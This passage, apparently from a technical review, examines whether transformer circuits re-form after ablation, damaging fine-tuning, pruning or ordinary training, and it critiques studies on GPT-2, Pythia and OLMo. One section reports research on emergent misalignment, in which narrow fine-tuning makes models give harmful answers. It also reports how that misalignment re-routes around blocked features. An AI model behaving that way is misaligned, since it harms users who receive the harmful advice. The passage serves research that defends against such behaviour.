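The size of the slope is 0.028 at the intact average of 3.56 and 0.033 after the ablation, at about 3.38. If nothing had compensated and the two names had tied, it would have been 0.5, about 15 times the post-ablation value. Further training would therefore push the model only weakly to rebuild its name movers, at least on these sentences.

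Compensation is so uneven on ordinary text that the average hides the tokens that matter most. A sentence on which compensation fails completely produces a gradient about 15 times as large as one on which it works. Most of the training signal to rebuild a circuit would come from these failures, and it would favour heads that can correct them.

The source of the compensation determines whether training has a replacement to build on. A head like 10.10 already attends to the right name and copies it, so small changes to its weights could make it a main head. Fine-tuning GPT-2 small does this to one backup head, as the next section describes. A smaller normalisation scale or a weaker opposing head also lowers the loss, but neither provides a head that can copy a name. In those cases, training would have a weaker gradient and no replacement to build on, so the circuit might return more slowly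 than if nothing had compensated.

A later neuron that cancels a constant fraction of a name-copying head's output could also slow the rebuilding. Suppose the neuron still subtracts 0.7 of whatever the head adds to a logit. Each unit that a returning head writes then raises the logit by only 0.3, so the gradient through that logit is 0.3 times what it would be without the neuron. The amount subtracted grows as the head recovers, unless training weakens the neuron too.

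Induction heads may differ. If later layers really do not compensate for them, removing most of them would leave a strong gradient.

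## A GPT-2 circuit damaged by fine-tuning and then restored

Few experiments have broken a known circuit, trained the model further and then re-examined its heads. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) did this with the same GPT-2 circuit in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with wrong answers until the circuit failed, then on the correct sentences until it worked again. The computation returned mostly to the heads that had performed it before the damage.

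### Altered sentences

The researchers generated 6,360 ordinary IOI sentences from 15 templates and 100 names. They also made three altered datasets of the same size. Bold type marks the word that differs from the ordinary sentence.

| Dataset | Example | Effect on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca | Copying the unrepeated name is right |
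| Name Moving | … Mark gave flowers to **Stephanie** | Copying either name is wrong |
| Subject Duplication | … Mark gave flowers to **Mark** | Copying the repeated name is right |
| Duplication | … **Tim** gave flowers to Rebecca | Copying one of the first two names is right |

Fine-tuning on the Duplication dataset did not noticeably change the circuit. This fits the explanation based on the training data, because the answer still appears earlier in the sentence and heads that copy names still lower the loss. The other two datasets penalise the circuit's usual answer, and fine-tuning on either one damaged the circuit.

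### Which heads lost their function

To see what a head does, Chhabra and colleagues plotted its attention from the final "to" to each name against the effect of its output on that name's logit. They calculated this effect by projecting the head's output onto the name's unembedding vector. They also ablated groups of heads and copied attention patterns from the damaged model into the original to find out which changes mattered.

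After three epochs (passes through the data) on the Name Moving sentences, the name movers could no longer copy the right name. For "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", the logit was 21.70 for Mary, followed by 21.40 for Elizabeth and 21.34 for Melissa. Mary was therefore only about 1.35 times as likely as Elizabeth, who isn't in the sentence. Longer training removed even this small preference.

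The researchers traced the failure to the S-inhibition heads, which now turned the name movers' attention away from both names instead of only from John. The fine-tuning also affected the backup and negative name movers. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Chhabra and colleagues report that the induction and previous-token heads still worked, but their signals no longer guided the S-inhibition heads strongly enough.

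A name mover can therefore lose its function without much change to its own weights. If the S-inhibition heads misdirect head 9.9, it will stop copying Mary, and it may start again once they recover. Its recovery would then be evidence of repair elsewhere in the circuit rather than relearning in 9.9. The paper swaps attention patterns and head outputs between models, but not weights. Putting 9.9's original weights into the damaged model would help show whether the fault is in its weights or its inputs. If the head still failed to copy, the damage to its inputs would be enough to explain the failure.

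The Subject Duplication sentences had a more drastic effect. After five epochs, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the repeated name. Head 9.9 now raised the repeated name's logit and lowered the correct name's. The negative name movers also reversed and now suppressed the repeated name. Ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect.

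The paper concludes that the damage was localised to the original circuit and introduced no new mechanisms. An appendix reports an exception, head 8.11, which was not in the 2022 circuit but started to copy the repeated name during fine-tuning.

### What clean retraining restored

The researchers then fine-tuned the damaged models on the clean sentences. They examined the Name Moving model after three epochs and the Subject Duplication model after five, the same number used to damage each one. Both models could do the task again, and head 9.9 again copied the right name, more strongly than in the original GPT-2.

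A new search in each restored model found a circuit much like the original, with some additional heads. These circuits accounted for 95% and 96% of the restored models' performance. Clean fine-tuning adds heads to the circuit even in an undamaged model, so the additional heads don't show that the damage moved the computation. A restored model should therefore be compared with one that had the same clean fine-tuning but no damage.

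It is also unclear how quickly the heads recovered, because the paper describes the circuit only after all three epochs, or 1,908 weight updates with batches of 10 sentences. The model may have regained the ability to do the task much sooner. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) studied synthetic tasks and found that fine-tuning usually left a model's abilities intact beneath a small learned change, called a wrapper. Further training on a task that needed a hidden ability restored that ability within a few gradient steps.

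The clean sentences also pushed the model strongly at first. By the formula in the previous section, the slope of the loss on the choice between the two names is almost 1 at the Subject Duplication model's logit difference of −11.06, compared with 0.028 in the original model. The first clean batches therefore pushed the damaged model towards the right name about 36 times as hard as they would have pushed an undamaged one. The push would be much weaker after an ablation that other heads had compensated for.

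The workshop version claims that the model recovers however extensive the damage. The published version omits this claim, and the retraining results cover only three and five epochs of damage. Repeating the same retraining after more epochs of damage would show whether, past some point, the computation returns more slowly or in other heads.

### The same test with years

A second task shows more clearly which heads returned. After "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should predict a number above 13. The score is the total probability of later years minus that of earlier years.

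Chhabra and colleagues damaged this ability by fine-tuning GPT-2 on sentences in which the war ended before it began, such as one lasting from 1713 to 1712. After three epochs, the score was −97%. Three epochs of retraining on correct sentences brought it to 94%, close to the 95% an undamaged model reached after three epochs of clean fine-tuning.

Much of the change took place in the layer 9 MLP, which switched from favouring later years to favouring earlier ones, then switched back. Head 9.1, which attends to the last two digits of the starting year and passes information to this MLP, dropped out of the circuit in the damaged model. After retraining, it returned with its usual attention pattern.

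The paper uses "ablated" to describe heads that were missing from the circuit that an automatic search found in the damaged model. Nobody set these heads' outputs to zero or replaced them.

| Group of heads | Members |
|---|---|
| In the undamaged, cleanly fine-tuned circuit but absent after damage | 0.2, 0.10, 1.11, 6.1, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Returned after retraining | 6.1, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Only in the damaged circuit | 7.2, 8.1, 10.7 |
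| Only in the restored circuit | 0.0, 0.4, 0.9, 6.4, 10.0, 11.8 |

All four missing heads from layer 6 onwards returned, which is good evidence that this part of the circuit re-formed in place. The three missing heads from layers 0 and 1 did not return, and three other heads in layer 0 joined the circuit. Some of the early computation may have moved to different heads, but a head whose effect is close to the search's cutoff can enter or leave the circuit even if its effect barely changes. Ablating the new layer 0 heads in both the restored and the undamaged model would show whether they contribute more in the restored one.

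### A backup head becomes a name mover

In the result most relevant to redundancy, Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the original, undamaged GPT-2 small on the clean IOI sentences. After three epochs, the model's average logit difference had risen to 11.56, and backup head 10.10 behaved like a main name mover. The head's logit attribution (its direct contribution to the logit difference) had increased from 0.4 to 1.8.

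This shows that further training can turn a backup head into a main one, as the redundancy explanation requires. But head 10.10 did not replace a lost head. The main name movers were still working and also became stronger, so the experiment doesn't show that a backup would take over if they were removed. A backup might take over faster in that case, because there would be more loss to reduce, or training might restore the main heads first.

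Most of the improvement came from heads already in the circuit. Newly added heads accounted for 2.2 of the circuit's logit difference of 11.50 after three epochs, and only 0.41 of 26.65 after 100 epochs. Even the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, grew stronger. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning likewise tended to strengthen existing circuits instead of creating new mechanisms.

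Fine-tuning may also have increased the circuit's redundancy. The model's compensation for ablating head 9.9 grew steadily during clean fine-tuning, then changed abruptly. The researchers suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads caused the increase, but they did not test this.

It is less clear whether backup heads helped restore the damaged circuit. Fine-tuning on the Name Moving sentences had impaired them too, so they were not intact replacements for the main name movers. Measuring every head's contribution every few dozen updates would show whether the backups recovered before the main name movers or at about the same time.

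### Why the computation returned in place

Fine-tuning leaves all four of a head's matrices trainable, so they can change again once training on clean sentences resumes. If the damaging phase is short, most weights may also still be close to their old values.

The paper's settings allow a rough estimate of how far the weights could have moved. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$, and the optimiser was a version of Adam. If the learning rate stayed constant and a weight's gradient always pointed in the same direction, three epochs would move the weight by about

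$$1{,}908 \times 10^{-5} \approx 0.019$$

If the gradient varied randomly around zero, the steps would largely cancel and the typical distance would be only

$$\sqrt{1{,}908} \times 10^{-5} \approx 0.0004$$

Most weights probably moved by somewhere between these two figures. Weight decay would have shrunk them by at most a further 0.2%. By comparison, resetting a head to random values with a typical size of 0.02 would usually move each weight by at least 0.02, in a direction unrelated to the head's old function.

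Small changes to many weights can together have a large effect, as the fall to −11.06 shows. But such a reversal is also easy to undo, because training on the clean sentences pushes the output back. If a head still attends to names and copies them, training only has to correct which name it favors. In the earlier model of three multiplied numbers, this would be like changing the sign of one number while the other two stayed large.

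It is therefore unsurprising that the circuit re-formed in place. This fits a weak form of the third explanation, that gradient descent easily finds the circuit again, since the weights may never have moved far from the old solution. The experiment also supports the explanation based on the training data, because the circuit's behaviour changed in whichever direction reduced the loss. It can't show how much each factor contributed, because the researchers retrained the model only on data that directly taught the task, and only when its heads had kept much of their structure.

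### Three controls that would separate the explanations

The paper does not report how far the weights moved. For each head, let $W_c$ be its weights after clean fine-tuning of an undamaged model, $W_d$ its weights after damage and $W_r$ its weights after restoration. A useful measure would be

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert W_r - W_c \rVert}{\lVert W_d - W_c \rVert}$$

The value of $\rho$ would help distinguish a return to the old solution from a new solution in the same head. A value near 0 would mean that retraining had brought the head back to almost the same weights as in the undamaged model. If retraining moved the head by the distance between $W_d$ and $W_c$ but in an unrelated direction, $\rho$ would be about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the head would have regained its function with different weights.

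A second control is to reset the damaged heads to random values before the same clean retraining. If the same heads recovered just as quickly, their surviving weights would not explain the result. If recovery slowed or moved to other heads, those weights probably mattered. Resetting the backup name movers as well would test whether they had helped. Resetting an equal number of unrelated heads in another copy would measure the general disruption that a reset causes.

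The third control would be to retrain the damaged model on unrelated text instead of IOI sentences. Chhabra and colleagues examined several undamaged models fine-tuned on other data. One trained on Wikipedia text had an average logit difference of 3.46, close to the original 3.55, while one trained on instructions reached 5.39. Fine-tuning on general text therefore doesn't necessarily destroy a working circuit, but these results don't show that it would repair a damaged one.

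Ordinary text also contains repeated names, so training on it could still restore the circuit by rewarding the same computation. A stricter test would remove every passage that mentions two or more people. If the circuit still returned, the cause might be training on other tasks that use the same heads. The direct reward for choosing the right name would be the more likely cause if the circuit returned only when the model trained on the IOI sentences.

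## Pruned components and recovery training

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller, and the deletion is supposed to be permanent. Further training, often called recovery training, then restores lost performance. If an ability comes back, the remaining parts may have taken it over, or the pruned parts may have re-formed.

### Removing half the neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned neurons, not attention heads, from the small language models DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model for three epochs to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Judging by the paper's numbering, a neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output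 vector. DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 each have seven layers of 768 neurons, counting the embedding layer, so half is about 2,700.

The table gives the average F1 score over three runs. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses names or marks the wrong words.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
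| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained 98% of its lost score within two epochs. Two epochs are about 3,750 weight updates, a large share of the roughly 5,600 used in the original fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because pruning also destroyed pretrained features, which had taken far longer to learn. Scores from the first few hundred updates would show more clearly whether the model relearned the task faster than it first learned it.

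Lo and colleagues tested random pruning only on DistilGPT2. They treat its slower recovery from random pruning as evidence that rapid relearning is specific to pruning neurons that represent a concept. But random pruning cut the model's score by half, while pruning the place-name neurons cut it by only 11%, so the randomly pruned model had much more to relearn. The result also casts doubt on the neuron ranking, since pruning the highest-ranked neurons hurt DistilGPT2 less than pruning random ones. DistilGPT2 ended above its starting score in both cases, perhaps only because of the eight additional epochs of training.

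### Where the place names went

To see where the concept was after retraining, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again and counted how many of the top half were in each layer. In DistilBERT, the final layer's share fell from 22.1% to 9.0%, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. They conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers.

Some of this shift would probably have happened even if training did not favour earlier layers, because pruning removed the largest share of neurons from the final layer. GPT-2 fits the conclusion less well, since its top-ranked neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across layers and the final layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. The DistilGPT2 results conflict, because the final layer of the intact model has 25.8% of the top-ranked neurons in the table for concept pruning but only 7.0% in the table for random pruning. One table may have its columns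 swapped. If the swap is in the concept pruning table, the concept moved towards the final layer.

Lo and colleagues also suggest that neurons relearn a concept more easily if they already respond to something similar. One DistilBERT neuron responded most to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" before pruning, and to "Maltese", "Palestinian" and "Damascus" after two epochs of retraining. This would support the redundancy explanation, but the evidence is mixed. When they pruned neurons for people's names, the last two layers represented the concept most strongly after retraining, yet the words that activated neurons there had little in common with the words that had activated them before. The average similarities were 0.11 and 0.04, where 1 means the same meaning. The researchers caution against drawing a definite link.

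### Did the pruned neurons stay at zero?

If a mask holds a neuron at zero, the neuron receives no gradient, just like a masked head, so the concept could return only in other neurons. The paper describes setting the weights to zero once, before retraining, and doesn't mention holding them there. But a figure caption identifies some pruned neurons as inactive, which suggests that at least those stayed at zero.

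The layer counts suggest that many others did not. The percentages for DistilGPT2 correspond to 672 top-half neurons in the final layer before pruning and 210 after retraining. If pruning removed those 672, only 96 of the layer's 768 neurons survived, so at least 114 of the later 210 came from the pruned group. Swapping the table's columns gives the same minimum.

So the concept probably returned partly in the pruned coordinates. But a pruned coordinate can also carry information without regaining its weights, because the residual stream passes along what earlier layers wrote there. Saving the pruned weights after each epoch would show whether they grew back.

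### Cutting connections between heads

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, studied pruning and retraining at the level of attention heads, but cut the connections between components instead of deleting whole heads. A connection, or edge, runs from each head or MLP to every later component that reads its output, and the experimenter can close any of these edges. The input to a reader $r$ is

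$$x_r = \sum_{w} \left[z_{wr}\,a_w + (1-z_{wr})\,\tilde a_w\right]$$

where $a_w$ is what component $w$ writes on the actual prompt and $\tilde a_w$ is what it writes on a matched prompt with a different answer. An open edge has $z_{wr}=1$. A closed edge has $z_{wr}=0$, so the reader receives a plausible signal with the wrong information. GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges of this kind.

The procedure starts with every edge open. In each round, it estimates how much each open edge matters to the chosen behaviour and closes the least important 30%. Keeping those edges closed, it then trains a LoRA adapter for up to 500 steps to make the pruned model's predictions match the original model's. It keeps the cut only if accuracy stays within 0.05 of the full model's and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by no more than 5% on a mixed set of other prompts. Otherwise, it restores the previous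 state and tries a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, 58 edges and 24 heads remained. Of these heads, 17 belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022, including all three name movers. Three of the eight backup name movers dropped out. Without weight updates, the same search left circuits 7.4 times larger on average across all the models and behaviours, so training helped the behaviour run through fewer connections.

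A retraining-only control left every edge open and trained the adapter the same way. The effective number of edges contributing to the behaviour barely changed, at 0.99 times its starting value. This is weak evidence because an unpruned model with a new adapter already matches the original, so training has almost nothing to correct. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task is a more useful comparison. Circuits found after fine-tuning were 4.7 times larger than those found through repeated pruning and retraining.

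Another control tested whether the behaviour could form through arbitrary connections. It kept a random set of edges, equal in number to those in the selected circuit, and trained the adapter for up to 2,000 steps. The random sets did not match the selected circuit's accuracy in any of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. This is weak evidence for the smallest circuits, because a handful of random edges would rarely connect the input to the output. But even with more than 200 edges, the random sets had a median accuracy of 0.479, compared with 0.969 for the selected circuits. Brief training with a small adapter was therefore not enough to rebuild the behaviour through arbitrary edges.

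### Whether the behaviour spread again

After pruning and retraining, Senthil Kumar restored all the pruned edges and cut the retained ones. If the behaviour had also survived outside the retained edges, the restored edges should have supported it.

| Behaviour | Accuracy with all edges open | Retained edges cut | Equally many random edges cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
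| Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Guessing gives 0.50 on the IOI task, so the behaviour still depended on the retained edges. But most of these edges already ranked highly in the original model, and cutting them there might have done similar damage. Making the same cut in the original model would show how much of the dependence came from retraining.

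A second test replaced each retained head that fed the final output with another head from the same layer, its sibling. Accuracy fell to chance or below in 30 of the 32 circuits. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on the IOI task fell from 0.970 to 0.475. The siblings weren't interchangeable with the retained heads, but the models weren't trained after the swap, so the siblings couldn't learn the computation as weak heads did in Singh and colleagues' image task.

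The behaviour therefore stayed in the retained connections as long as the others were closed during training. Nobody reopened the closed connections and continued training to see whether the behaviour would spread again. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that permanently masks named heads, retrains the model and maps the new circuit. Such a study would be the closest test of whether a removed circuit re-forms elsewhere in the model.

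### Blocking a feature while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, blocks directions in the residual stream during fine-tuning instead of removing heads or neurons. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. On every forward pass, the method replaces a layer's output $h$ with

$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

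Later layers don't receive the deleted part, and the gradient passing back through $h'$ has no component along $V$. Writing in the blocked directions at that layer therefore doesn't lower the training loss.

The timing of setting features to zero appears to matter a great deal. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a language model on insecure code labelled with warnings not to use it. The share of answers containing insecure code rose from 16.7% to 76.7%. The rate was 88% when four related features were set to zero only while the model generated answers, but 0% when they were held at zero during fine-tuning.

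This contrasts with induction heads, which returned after repeated resets, but the evidence is limited. The 0% rate is lower than the model's rate before fine-tuning, so the method may have suppressed more than the newly learned behaviour. The reported rates for the different kinds of training data are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests small samples.

Researchers also use the method against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified directions in a 14-billion-parameter model along which activations differed when the same text was attributed to a reckless or a careful speaker. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while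 blocking random directions made no difference. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the block interfered with ordinary learning too.

An independent test was less successful. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), blocking five directions in a middle layer during fine-tuning modestly reduced the biases that fine-tuning normally introduced, but substantial bias remained in every model.

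### When another solution is available

A blocked feature is more likely to stay absent if the model can fit the training data without it. The following calculation illustrates why and is not from any of these papers. Let $p$ be the contribution of an unwanted feature and $q$ that of a narrower solution to the same task. Suppose the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(1-p-q)^2$$

and that the unwanted feature learns four times as fast:

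$$\frac{dp}{dt}=4(1-p-q),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=1-p-q$$

When $p$ and $q$ both start at zero, training ends with $p=0.8$ and $q=0.2$. If a block holds $p$ at zero, $q$ rises to 1 and the loss falls to zero, so $p$ stays at zero even after the block is removed. But if $q$ cannot grow either, the loss stays at 0.5, and $p$ starts to rise as soon as its block is removed.

Induction is closer to the second case, because a model can predict a repeat of random tokens only from their earlier occurrence. Insecure code is different because a model can learn to write it without becoming harmful on every other subject.

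Two papers provide direct evidence that such a narrower solution exists. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, on average, models had completed 93% of their learning on the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) eliminated misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter coding model while keeping 98% of the task performance gained from fine-tuning. They argue against deleting a direction from the activations because the model may need it for the task, a need that might explain Nadaf's result. Instead, they removed the part of each weight gradient that would have made the model rely more on that direction.

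Nadaf also applied a projection to the weight gradient, but it had no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6% compared with 26.7% in the control. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took their directions from the weight changes of an earlier fine-tuning run, while Nadaf took directions from activations in the original model. Blocking one direction in the weights may therefore achieve little if training can produce the same activations through other weights.

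Even when a model can learn the task another way, the unwanted behaviour may still find a different route. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised changes in 20 features at layer 20 of a 32-layer model whenever fine-tuning pushed them towards misalignment. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty was proportional to

$$\max(0,\; z_k-z_k^{\text{base}})^2$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in the original model. After one epoch of training on bad financial advice, a strong penalty had reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers were incoherent. With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned.

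The researchers tested where the returning misalignment came from. It still returned when they froze every layer after layer 20, so those layers didn't need to change. When they replaced the layer 20 activations with the original model's during generation, the misalignment disappeared, which places the cause at or before that layer. They searched again and found other features in layer 20 that could produce misalignment, and penalising these along with the original set kept the rate of misalignment lower.

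This is good evidence that training can route a behaviour around a blocked representation, but only indirect evidence about re-formation, because the penalty began before the model had become misaligned. The penalty also discouraged the chosen features without holding them at zero, so they may still have contributed a little.

### A recovered score and a recovered circuit

A model can regain its score without regaining its old circuit. If every sentence in an IOI test had the form "When Mary and John went out, John gave milk to", a model that always copies the first name would score 100% without using the fact that John appears twice. If half the sentences began "When John and Mary" instead, it would score only 50%. Senthil Kumar used both orders, which rules out this shortcut.

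The place-name results have no comparable safeguard. After pruning, DistilBERT might have relied more on capital letters or phrases such as "flew to" and less on recognising the names themselves. Both methods could produce the same F1 score. The neuron rankings don't resolve this, because they show which neurons respond to place names but not which ones the model uses. Testing the model on invented names and ablating the newly top-ranked neurons would help distinguish the two.

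A recovered circuit should carry out the same intermediate steps, and changing one of those steps should change the answer predictably. Senthil Kumar tested this by replacing the signal that the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. The answer changed as the 2022 account of the circuit predicts in 93.0% of cases, compared with 64.5% in unmodified GPT-2. Random edges gave the predicted change 3% of the time.

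The retrained model therefore seems to use the published mechanism more consistently than the original did. It kept part of the old circuit and relied on it more heavily, rather than restoring the original network. Chhabra and colleagues likewise examined both the heads and the score after restoring their damaged circuits, whereas Lo and colleagues showed only that performance returned and that neurons again responded to the pruned concept.

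## Circuits that change heads with no removal

Finding a circuit in new heads after a removal is evidence of replacement only if the circuit moved further than it would have in ordinary training. Several studies have measured how far circuits move when nothing is removed.

### One algorithm, changing heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, and its developers saved 154 checkpoints. The researchers studied four tasks, including IOI and completing a range of years. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

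Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely fell much, but individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to move names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Near the end of training, head 5.9 stopped raising the score of the next item in ordered sequences such as numbers and weekdays, a behavior that helps with the year task. Head 11.0 began to do more of this at the same time.

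Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm had changed by scoring three steps of the IOI circuit in the models with 160 million parameters or more. Each score is the share of a step's effect that comes from heads of the expected type. For example, if S-inhibition heads account for 0.6 of a total effect of 1.0 on the name movers, the score is 60%. The researchers reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so a score could stay level when one name mover replaced another. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift sharply when heads changed roles.

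This is good evidence that the general algorithm survived, but a score of 50% means that half of the effect comes from heads that don't fit the description. The researchers also tracked the algorithm only for the IOI task. For the other tasks, they compared which components belonged to the circuit at different checkpoints. Larger models tended to have more stable circuits, though the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" could change considerably even late in training.

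The stable performance fits the training-data explanation, because a right answer lowers the loss whichever head produces it. Compensation without training may also have kept performance steady as different heads took over the task. Tigges and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it.

### Induction heads that stayed, joined and left

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* examines Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B at eight to ten checkpoints each. It measures a head's selectivity on random sequences containing A B … A, dividing the head's attention to B by a baseline for evenly spread attention. A head counts as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50.

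The table compares the last checkpoint with the first one at which any head passed. The counts are calculated from the circuit sizes and overlaps in the paper.

| Model | Training tokens | Heads in both circuits | Joined later | Lost the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 3.0 trillion | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5.1 trillion | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Across the three models, six of the eleven heads in the original circuits dropped out, and five of the ten heads in the final circuits were new. Some of the lost heads had been among the strongest. OLMoE's top two heads at the start fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. One of Pythia's lost heads was closer to borderline, falling from 164 to about the threshold.

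The overlap of about a third mentioned earlier does not show these differences. It is 2 of 6 heads in Pythia and 1 of 3 in OLMo, but Pythia's circuit lost three heads, while OLMo's only grew. Comparing two checkpoints also misses heads that joined the circuit and left in between. OLMo seems to have had at least one such head, because three or more of its heads passed the threshold at 23 billion tokens, when at most two of the final three could have done so.

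The threshold of 50 is a choice, so the paper repeats the comparison with thresholds from 30 to 100 and finds overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5. It also estimates the noise by measuring attention to randomly chosen positions in Pythia at five checkpoints. Selectivity was below about 2 in 99% of these tests, so a head is very unlikely to score 50 by chance.

The same measurements show how much partial capacity a model may have. From step 5,000 on, 33 to 43 of Pythia's 128 heads were more selective than this noise level, though only three were in the final circuit. The redundancy explanation depends on weaker heads like these as starting points, but their attention alone doesn't show that they copy the right token or that training would strengthen them after a removal.

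### Heads that lose the pattern but still matter

A head can stop attending like an induction head and still help with induction. To check whether the heads that had lost the pattern still helped, the paper zeroes them. In Pythia, zeroing all three of these heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but made no difference at the end of training. By then they had become attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text.

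In OLMoE, zeroing the heads that had stopped being induction heads still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end, compared with 10.3 at the start. The two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, like those in the IOI circuit, and may help the model find the token to copy. A third had become an attention sink, and zeroing it had almost no effect. Zeroing another duplicate-token head, which had never been an induction head, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

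A study of attention patterns alone would therefore have overestimated how much of OLMoE's circuit had moved. The behaviour also changed, so the turnover in these two models is not a clean case of different heads producing the same performance. Accuracy on this test must have been above 10% when the circuits formed, because zeroing a few heads at that point lowered it by more than 10 points, but final accuracy was only about 4–5%.

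No head that became an attention sink stopped being one, and the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Removing a circuit late in training would therefore leave few heads that are not already sinks, which could make it harder for the circuit to re-form elsewhere than early in training. Nobody has tested whether a sink would change its role if the induction heads disappeared. The study covers only one training run per model, so another run might lose different heads or a different number of them.

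### A grammar circuit that moved to an earlier layer

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how models make a verb agree with its subject. A model should prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researchers tracked this ability in Pythia 1B and in ten training runs of Pythia 410M with different random seeds.

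For each head, they measured how much the model's preference depended on it. Let $G_b$ be the average log-probability advantage of the right verb over the wrong one. They replaced the head's output with its average, giving $G_{\text{avg}}$, or with its output on the sentence whose subject has the other number, giving $G_{\text{swap}}$. If $G_s$ is the preference on that other sentence, measured for the same verb, then

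$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{avg}}}{G_b}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

At the end of training in Pythia 1B, $G_b$ was 3.48 and $G_s$ was −3.48. Averaging the output of head 13.7 lowered the preference to 1.15, so the head's necessity was 67%. Swapping its output reversed the preference to −1.25, so its sufficiency was 68%.

The table gives the smaller of the two scores for each head on the sentences that the researchers used to find the circuit.

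| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The model already got verb agreement right in 99.0% of test pairs at step 2,000, and in 94.8% at the end of training, so the main head changed long after the model had learned the task. Head 13.7 became the main head without any ablation, but if someone had ablated head 15.7 at step 5,000 and continued training, head 13.7 would have looked like its replacement.

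Earlier parts of the circuit were more stable. Yao and colleagues ranked MLP neurons at the subject by their contribution and took the smallest top-ranked set with at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. At step 18,000 this set had 21 neurons, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. As head 13.7 grew stronger, neurons that had fed head 15.7 began to feed head 13.7 instead. This is indirect evidence that a head can join a circuit more easily when the information it needs is already there, as that information would be after induction heads are reset.

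None of the ten smaller models had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000, and the top head changed in six of them. The new top head was in an earlier layer in three of those six, a later layer in two and the same layer in one, so the move to an earlier layer in Pythia 1B is not a general rule. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, widely spread circuit serves as a scaffold for a smaller one, but they leave the cause open. Competition between possible circuits, as in the small transformers discussed earlier, could also be the cause.

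### Two training runs that lost part of the circuit

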